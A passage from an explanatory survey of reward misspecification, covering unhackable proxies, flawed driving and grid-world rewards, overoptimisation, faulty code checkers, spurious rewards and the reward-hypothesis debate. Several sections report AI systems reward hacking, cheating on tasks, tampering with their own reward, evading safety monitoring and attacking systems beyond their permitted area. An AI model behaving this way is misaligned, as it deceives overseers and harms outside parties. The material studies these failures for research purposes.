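A proxy reward is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same return when one of them is truly better. Whether a proxy is unhackable depends on the environment and on which policies the learner can adopt.

Two kinds of proxy reward are always unhackable but of little interest. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies as the true reward does. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

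Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and 0 for the kitchen, is unhackable. To raise its proxy score, the robot must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and it gives up at most the kitchen, so the true return cannot fall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. It gives 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, but the true returns are 1 and 2.

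The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and cleans nothing otherwise earns 0.5 on the proxy, while one that always cleans the kitchen earns 0. Their true returns are 0.5 and 1, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove the same for every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the learner can choose any probabilities for its actions, the only unhackable proxies are the trivial and the equivalent ones. The proof is simplest for a learner that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst one throughout. Any other policy has the same return as some mixture of these two. Suppose a policy matches a mixture with a 60% chance of the best policy on the proxy, but one with only a 40% chance on the true reward. An even mixture then scores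 lower than that policy on the proxy and higher on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is unhackable only if every policy matches the same mixture on both rewards, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

A longer proof covers learners that make a new random choice at each step. Restricting the learner to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or that act almost predictably, doesn't help.

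A finite list of policies, by contrast, always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. Suppose the model in the four-reply example had to pick one reply and always give it. Without the speed bonus, the checker gives 1 to A and D and 0 to B and C, while the true reward is 1 for A and 0 for the rest. The two rewards never rank a pair of replies in opposite orders, so the checker would be unhackable. But a language model gives each reply with some probability, which makes the checker hackable. Switching from giving A and B equally often to always giving D raises the checker's average score from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.

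The theorem matters less in practice than it might seem to, because the definition counts every reversal, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to produce it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward would rank that behaviour low. They stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They conclude that anyone who trains on a reward has to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

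Later work uses a weaker definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold. In the four-reply example, the starting model has a true return of 0.30, and the checker's scores correlate at 0.97 with the true rewards of its replies. A policy that always gives D has a true return of 0, so it counts as hacking. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength 0.1 gives D five times as often as the starting model does, but it doesn't count as hacking because it gives a correct program 95% of the time.

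### Three kinds of fault

A reward has a wrong weight if it counts the right things in the wrong proportions. Suppose cleaning the kitchen is truly worth 3 points, the bedroom 1.5 and the attic 1, but the robot earns 1 point for each room. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth half a point more than the two together.

A reward function gives no weight to a consideration that its designer leaves out. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a driving reward that covers progress towards the destination but not passengers' comfort, which may lead to harsh acceleration. Sometimes the designer had no reason to expect the missing consideration. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer rewards a robot according to the terrain it crosses but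 never considers lava. When the robot comes to lava, its terrain classifier gives a meaningless answer, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary and the robot may drive into it.

A learner can game a measurement by raising it without achieving what it is supposed to measure. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the model scoring it.

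These faults need different fixes. New weights can correct a wrong proportion, and a new term can add a missing consideration, but neither helps when the measurement records a success that never happened, as the four-reply checker does.

### How people write rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them closely, mostly by corresponding with their authors. At least 13 of the 19 used rewards for driving in a particular way, such as keeping near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These rules usually help, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers studied closely used such shaping rewards, and none of the eight separated them from the true reward or discussed whether they were safe.

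The researchers then compared two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to calculate both returns, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher. Such a reward is easy to write by accident. If a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres and loses 10 points for a collision, crashing halfway through a 5-kilometre trip earns 15 points, and staying parked earns 0.

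Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If parking is worth 0, driving and parking are equally good when the number of successful trips per crash equals the crash penalty divided by the reward for a successful trip. With 10-kilometre trips, setting that point at one crash per 100,000 kilometres requires a penalty about 10,000 times the reward. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have favoured driving at 2,000 times the crash rate per kilometre that the researchers estimated for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

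These calculations leave out discounting, which was used in training in nearly all the papers, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The trained cars also did better than their rewards would suggest, and Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published policies. They suspect that trial and error had removed them. In all eight papers whose design process they learned about, the designers had trained an agent, watched it and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This process fixes only the bad behaviour that the agent happens to show. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train for longer with the final reward than while adjusting it, which gives the agent more time to find the remaining faults.

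In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how people design reward functions by trial and error. Of 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's goal was to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Food was in one corner and water in another, the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function had just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

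Giving the agent 1 point whenever it was not hungry and 0 otherwise was a simple, correct solution. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, yet 97% of the participants added something to guide the agent. 53% of participants submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task for at least some positions of the food and water. 83% of the reward functions worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

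One participant assigned a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat, even though the values look reasonable as a ranking of how good the four conditions are. An agent that keeps drinking at the water gets 0.3 at every step, while one that goes to the food risks a long run of −1s if thirst returns on the way. Among the participants, 83% reasoned about how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time.

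Booth and colleagues also found that a good reward for one learner may be a bad one for another. They trained agents with 5,196 different sets of the four numbers and ranked the sets by how long the agents went without hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one (1 means an identical order and 0 an unrelated one). When they compared four learning algorithms using 107 reward functions, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

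In the study with 30 people, 15 of the 22 assessable participants (68%) had overfitted their rewards, meaning that they had tried and rejected a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant an average of at least four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode. The researchers ignored the algorithm each participant had chosen when making this comparison, so the result shows that the rewards transferred poorly to other learners, which is a milder fault than failing to describe the task. The study shows that trained people can get a reward's four numbers wrong even when they can see the true measure of success, but one small grid world cannot establish how often professional designers make such mistakes.

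### More capable agents and stronger optimisation

A faulty reward may do no harm until a learner is good enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained neural networks of widely varying sizes on each, and measured the true reward each network earned.

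| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic response | Too little weight on health | No |
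| Epidemic response | Political cost missing | Yes, suddenly |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights and for four of the other five. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but a learner plausibly has more room to exploit a consideration that the reward leaves out or measures badly than one it weights wrongly.

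In one of the traffic tasks, a trained policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of traffic. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, but larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road so that the far more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time, because the cars stopped on the slip road never reached their destinations.

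The sudden change here came from a larger network, whereas the jumps at ties discussed earlier come from a change in the reward. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of trouble. Checking how well the proxy tracked the true reward would not have helped much either, since Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the two in most cases.

Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In the video game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, which earned them more points. Longer training can lower the true reward even when larger networks do not. On a game proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell as training continued.

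Pan and colleagues could calculate the true reward because they had written it, but when the true reward is human judgement, every measurement costs money. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the training data, and a proxy model learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised replies against the proxy while tracking the gold score. Past a certain point, further optimisation lowered the gold score. The relationship between optimisation and gold score was smooth and varied predictably with the size of the proxy model, whereas the true reward fell suddenly in Pan's experiments.

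The gold model could score as many replies as the experiment needed. But its labels are less noisy than human labels, since human annotators typically agree with one another on only 60 to 75% of comparisons. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels may also make the same errors as the gold model, in which case the experiment would not detect errors that a person would notice.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the study of overoptimization to methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Much of the research since then has focused on automatic checkers.

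### Language models trained against faulty checkers

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with unreliable checkers, concludes that the outcome depends on the structure of the errors, the starting model and the training conditions. In one study it covers, Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. The length of training, the strength of regularisation and how much reward the model can earn legitimately help determine whether a faulty checker only slows learning or leaves the model worse off.

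The largest experiment of this kind comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a normal training run in which the developer made no serious effort to prevent or detect hacking.

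The model learned to exploit the environments, and its behaviour also got worse elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it left its permitted area and attacked other systems to get the answers. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and evade safety monitoring, and it gave dangerous advice when a grader would reward it. Its written reasoning was strongly focused on satisfying the grader. The checkpoint this training started from never made an unauthorised attack in the same tests.

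The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or no misconduct that would score well. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. They warn that the problem would have been very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

This model comes closer to Turner's "reward optimizer" than the earlier o3 checkpoints, because it would interfere with the reward itself. The comparison with the starting checkpoint is strong evidence that the additional training caused the change, but it doesn't fully isolate reward hacking as the cause, because the later model had also been through much more reinforcement learning. Training a third model for as long on corrected versions of the same environments would separate the effect of reward hacking from that of longer training. Qi and colleagues call their conclusion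 tentative, and consider reward hacking a plausible risk factor behind recent real incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems.

Similar tendencies also appear to arise outside deliberate experiments. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without special prompting. In an assessment of security incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The company has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

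### Cheating at test time

Studies of finished models leave the weights unchanged and count how often the models cheat on a set of tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the rest of the range, including 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and a high of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

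More capable models did not consistently cheat more in these results. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models and had the lowest rate. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Pan's agents learned only from their proxies, whereas developers of current models also work to prevent cheating, so the models differ in several ways besides capability.

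The exact order of the best models is uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of several others. Chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 60%, though. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Gray Swan's category is also broader than reward hacking in the sense used here. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which can happen without any fault in a scoring rule. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), likewise counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. Nobody had prompted the models in its tests to cheat, and the institute treats its cheating rates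 as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

How often a model cheats at test time depends partly on its instructions, so a high rate doesn't show that a faulty reward taught it to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three prompts. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Stricter prompts reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5% with no retraining. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when warned.

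What an agent sees other agents do can matter even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

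Prompts and examples can therefore greatly change how often a model cheats without changing its weights. But the tendency may still come from training. A model may have learned to cheat wherever its surroundings suggest that cheating will be accepted, and a warning or a teammate's example would then change how often it cheats. To measure the contribution of training, researchers have to compare differently trained models on the same prompts, as Qi and colleagues did with their two checkpoints. The tracker's models come from several companies and differ in data, size and safety training as well as rewards, so it can't show how much of a given rate comes from faulty rewards.

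### Random rewards that improved a model

The results of *Spurious Rewards* (2025) are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that behaviour depends on the exact reward. Shao and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 21.4 percentage points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

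Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated part of the experiment. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers both noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. An instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model improved only marginally. The paper also found that the prompt format lowered the score of the Qwen model without instruction tuning, so its measured starting accuracy was probably too low, and part of its apparent gain may have come from adapting to the format.

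It is not obvious why random rewards would help. If every reply earns 0.5 on average, the expected reward J is also 0.5, so the expected step π_a(r_a − J) is zero for every reply. Individual updates change the model, but they should cancel out over time.

One explanation is clipping, a common safeguard that stops an update from pushing a token further once its probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches the upper limit at 0.06, but one at 0.9 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.08 and no probability exceeds 1. Downward pushes stop at a 20% fall for both tokens. Random pushes can therefore favour tokens that were already likely, and so strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code, and Shao and colleagues propose that training amplified this useful habit.

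Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training with random rewards might therefore have helped the model recall answers without much improving its ability to work them out.

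Neither explanation has settled the matter. Some researchers calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal. They also report gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family, and attribute these gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping with random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible replies. It also says its training problems are unlikely to overlap with Qwen's training data. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

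The prompt may supply some of the information that the reward lacks. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of mathematics problems. Some strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and others came alone. After 500 training steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions. They conclude that the instruction can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, which some random updates then strengthen. They found the same pattern in a Qwen model and a Llama model.

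These results show that a change in behaviour during training need not come from the content of the reward. They are weaker evidence against the argument about exploiting errors. A coin toss gives every policy the same expected reward, so in Skalse's terms it is a trivial proxy, which is always unhackable, and a model trained on it has no error to exploit. The improvement from rewards for incorrect answers is harder to reconcile with the argument, because those rewards favoured the wrong behaviour. It resembles the earlier finding that simulated robots hopped well after training on wrong rewards because the recorded data had a helpful bias. In the language model, the helpful bias came from pre-training, and the Llama results suggest that a designer cannot rely on it.

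The same results make rising accuracy a poor test of a reward function. A designer who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a worthless checker and saw accuracy rise by 21 points would probably conclude that the checker worked. Training a second copy with random rewards would expose the mistake.

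## Whether the single number is to blame

Every faulty reward described so far gave the learner a single number, which is an obvious possible cause of the faults, but these rewards also had other features in common. All of them evaluated the learner's behaviour without showing it what to do, many depended only on the finished result, and most stayed the same throughout training.

### Four separate properties

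The checker in the four-reply example returns one number, evaluates rather than instructs, looks only at the finished program and never changes. A designer could change any one of these properties and keep the other three.

| Property changed | Feedback the model would receive |
|---|---|
| Several numbers instead of one | The test result and the speed bonus as two scores: 1 and 0 for A, 1 and 0.05 for D |
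| Instruction instead of evaluation | The number 1, standing for reply A, after every attempt |
| Steps instead of the outcome | One score for each part of the program as the model finishes it |
| Revised instead of fixed | One score for the finished program, from tests that the designer updates every week after reading some of the replies |

The two scores in the first row are still evaluative, because they describe the reply the model wrote and don't identify the best one. The single number in the second row is fully instructive, because it identifies the correct reply whatever the model did. A thermostat's target temperature is also an instruction given as one number. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), Richard Sutton contrasts a system that holds a room at a set temperature, which is told what to do and drives its error to zero, with a reward maximiser, which has to work out what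 to do.

### The reward hypothesis

The theoretical case for a single number rests on the reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* attributes to Sutton in 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of one number received over time. The hypothesis is about what rewards can express, not whether designers can write them correctly. If it is false for some goal, every single-number reward for that goal is misspecified, however careful the designer.

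In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

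For example, suppose a robot cleans a kitchen and then a hall, and can sweep or mop each one. The designer wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which. The reward function has four numbers: k₁ and k₂ for sweeping and mopping the kitchen, and h₁ and h₂ for sweeping and mopping the hall. The acceptable policies earn k₁ + h₂ and k₂ + h₁. The unacceptable ones earn k₁ + h₁ and k₂ + h₂. Each pair adds up to k₁ + k₂ + h₁ + h₂, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for best, the unacceptable ones tie with them.

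The task depends on how two decisions relate, but the reward function scores each decision separately. Giving the robot a memory solves the problem without adding a second number. If the state records what the robot did in the kitchen, the designer can give 1 point for doing the other job in the hall. Two scores would also work, if the designer counted sweeping and mopping separately and required at least one of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that never choose at random, some multidimensional reward picks out that set.

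Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose tasks at random, so this doesn't show how often the limit matters in practice. The paper also shows that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. This result may matter more to someone who doesn't know where a learner will be used.

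When a suitable reward exists, the algorithm finds it efficiently. One test used a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on the constructed reward learned one of them, while an agent trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, learned slightly different behaviour. One number per step could therefore express this task, even though the usual reward failed to. However, the algorithm needs the acceptable policies as input, so it helps only a designer who already knows what the agent should do.

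### When one number is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, and between lotteries over histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if these preferences meet five conditions:

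1. Completeness: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: a preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
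5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

If t·h is the history h with the step t placed in front, the theorem gives a value u for every history such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor that may differ from step to step. Subtracting this equation for two histories A and B gives

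u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

The cleaning task breaks the fifth condition. After sweeping the kitchen, the robot should mop the hall, and after mopping the kitchen, it should sweep the hall. Let A stand for mopping the hall and B for sweeping it. The bracket would have to be positive in one case and negative in the other, but it doesn't depend on what happened in the kitchen.

The first four conditions are the classical ones for maximising expected utility. A single number can express any goal that meets them, as long as the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is then the value of the history after the step minus its value before. If a goal breaks only the fifth condition, the reward therefore needs more memory but can still be a single number, which is not possible for a goal that breaks any of the first four.

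A limit on an average can do this. Suppose a factory has three modes, and its manager wants to make as many items as possible while keeping average emissions at or below 10 units a day.

| Mode | Items per day | Emissions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 5 |
| Medium | 5 | 10 |
| High | 9 | 15 |

Medium is better than High because High exceeds the limit on average emissions. But if the factory has to run in Low on a random half of its days, using Medium on the other days gives an average of 3.5 items, while using High gives 5.5. High is now better, because its average emissions are exactly 10, which the limit allows. Mixing both options with Low therefore reverses the preference. This violates independence, so the factory can't have this preference if it maximises the average of a score.

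Adding a penalty for emissions doesn't solve this. If the score is items minus a weight times emissions, High is best at any weight below 0.7 and Low at any weight above it. At exactly 0.7, the wanted half-and-half mixture is among the best policies, but so is running in High every day. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this type can violate continuity as well as independence.

Some goals also violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose values can't be compared or put on a common scale. Someone may have no view on how much justice to give up for mercy, which is not the same as being indifferent between the two.

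These theorems imply that a suitable scalar reward exists for most goals that designers work with, but they don't make it easy to find. The preferences in Bowling's theorem cover every possible history, including those no designer has imagined, and the earlier failures came from these unimagined histories.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis and proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In one example, an agent earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and build a pebble-collecting company. They held that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a method for the general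 problem of maximising reward will also solve special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single score is the special case, since it is a list of scores with only one entry. They also pointed out that weighted sums can't reach every reasonable compromise. For example, no weight on emissions makes the factory's Medium mode the best choice. A formula that isn't a weighted sum could select it. If the reward equaled the day's output when emissions were 10 or less, and 0 otherwise, Medium would earn 5, Low 2 and High 0. So a single number can enforce a daily limit, even though it can't express a limit on average emissions.

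A strict order of priorities is harder to reduce to a number. Suppose a self-driving car should put safety first and use speed only to break ties. If a collision loses 1,000 points and a saved minute earns 1, the car will risk a collision to save a minute whenever the chance of one is below 1 in 1,000. Raising the penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. This goal violates continuity, as Vamplew and colleagues' argument requires, but few designers would want to apply it strictly, because a car that avoided all added risk would never drive.

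Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. They argue that one signal couldn't combine animals' separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Sutton's best reply is in the AIhub interview, where he says reward is enough to specify the problem but not to supply a method for solving it. An agent could develop many internal drives to maximise one external reward. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises only reproductive fitness, and that an agent might in principle build its own internal rewards, but they think it more practical for designers to supply several from the start. The biological evidence therefore doesn't settle whether a designer should use one reward or several.

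Their safety argument bears more directly on misspecification. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that enslaves humanity to make paperclips. A list of scores would restrain such an agent only if one of them measured the harm it did, and a designer who thought to measure harm could also include it in a single total. The advantage of separate scores is that people can see and change the trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues propose that the agent learn good policies for many trade-offs, so that an overseer can select one and change the selection after later reviews without retraining the agent. They argue that engineers are unlikely to get the objectives right the first time, but acknowledge that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers anyway.

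Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, have since moved some way towards this position. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they acknowledge that pursuing one reward signal doesn't on the surface seem suited to a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements according to the user's goal and outputs a single number. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reports of satisfaction would then adjust the network and help correct misalignment.

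Silver and Sutton still use a single number but no longer use a fixed formula. Both sides now rely on people to revise the objective, and they differ mainly in what those people can adjust. But reported satisfaction is also a proxy. A user who is pleased with a flattering fitness plan will adjust the reward in the wrong direction. Separate scores would at least show that the user's heart rate had not improved.

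### Two replies with the same score

The drawback of a single total is easiest to see when two different faults produce the same score. Suppose a designer scores replies for accuracy and politeness and averages the two.

| Reply | Accuracy | Politeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but rude | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Polite but wrong | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |

A learner that receives only a score of 0.6 can't tell whether to correct its facts or be more polite. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, where criticism of a redundant reply and criticism of a reply full of typos both become 0.8. If a group contains only the two replies in the table, both scores equal the group's mean and the model learns nothing from them.

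The weights determine which reply training favours. With 51% of the weight on accuracy, the accurate reply scores 0.608 and the polite one 0.592, so training favours the accurate one. With 49% on accuracy, it favours the polite one. Group normalisation amplifies the small gap in scores. In a group with four replies of each type, the favoured replies get an advantage of +1 and the others −1 under either weighting, so moving two percentage points of weight reverses the direction of learning without weakening it.

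Suppose the model also writes a reply that is accurate and polite 1% of the time, and splits the rest equally between the two faulty replies. The good reply scores 1 whatever the weights, so always giving it is the best policy. But with 70% of the weight on accuracy and raw rewards, the expected first step is 0.077 for the accurate, rude reply and only 0.004 for the good one, so the model would become ruder early in training. The weights here affect what the model learns first. They would affect the final policy only if no reply did well on both scores or if training ended early.

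Reporting accuracy and politeness as separate scores would show the learner which quality was missing, but wouldn't supply the correct fact or a kinder sentence. Someone would still have to decide how to weight the scores when one reply is more accurate and another more polite, because a policy gradient step multiplies the change by one number. Separate scores let the designer make that decision later, and change it.

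Researchers sometimes check the effect of a weight in the reward before training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes agents that search for information to answer questions. Their reward combines two scores, each from 0 to 1, into a single number by adding the quality of the answer to 0.25 times a measure of progress in finding the right material. A perfect answer always outscores a worthless one, but progress can outweigh a smaller difference in quality. For example, an answer of quality 0.4 with full progress earns 0.65, while one of quality 0.6 with no progress earns 0.6. To help choose the weight, the researchers measured how often different weights changed the order of answers in 3,840 saved attempts.

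### How much each property contributes

One way to find which property of a faulty reward causes the fault is to change a single property and see whether the fault remains. Splitting the four-reply checker's total into two scores doesn't help. The fraudulent program D matches the correct program A on the tests and beats it on speed, so A scores lower than D with any positive weights.

Compressing several measures into one number is a more plausible cause of error when the designer measures the right things and weights them wrongly. But of the five proxies that failed as networks grew in Pan and colleagues' experiments, only one had a wrong weight. Separate scores would not have fixed the other four, which suggests, on a small sample, that compression is the smaller part of the problem. Compression probably matters more in driving. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues assessed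 favoured crashing over staying parked, and a separate count of crashes would have made that hard to miss.

Some cheating gets a high score because the score depends only on the outcome. D would lose its advantage if someone scored its code as well as its output. Marklund and colleagues consider objectives based only on outcomes especially dangerous in very capable agents, although such objectives also let a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Scoring steps also creates ways to cheat, such as pacing back and forth to collect progress points.

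Evaluation accounts for more of the problem than either of these, because every failure here required a learner to try something and receive too high a score for it. A learner that receives instruction has no score to exploit, and its remaining errors come from the teacher's mistakes or from situations the teacher never covered. Evaluation makes a learner vulnerable to bad measurement, but it is harmless when the scores are right.

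Evaluative feedback is often unavoidable. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton points out that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the pupil which muscles to move to say it.

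## Feedback that says more than a score

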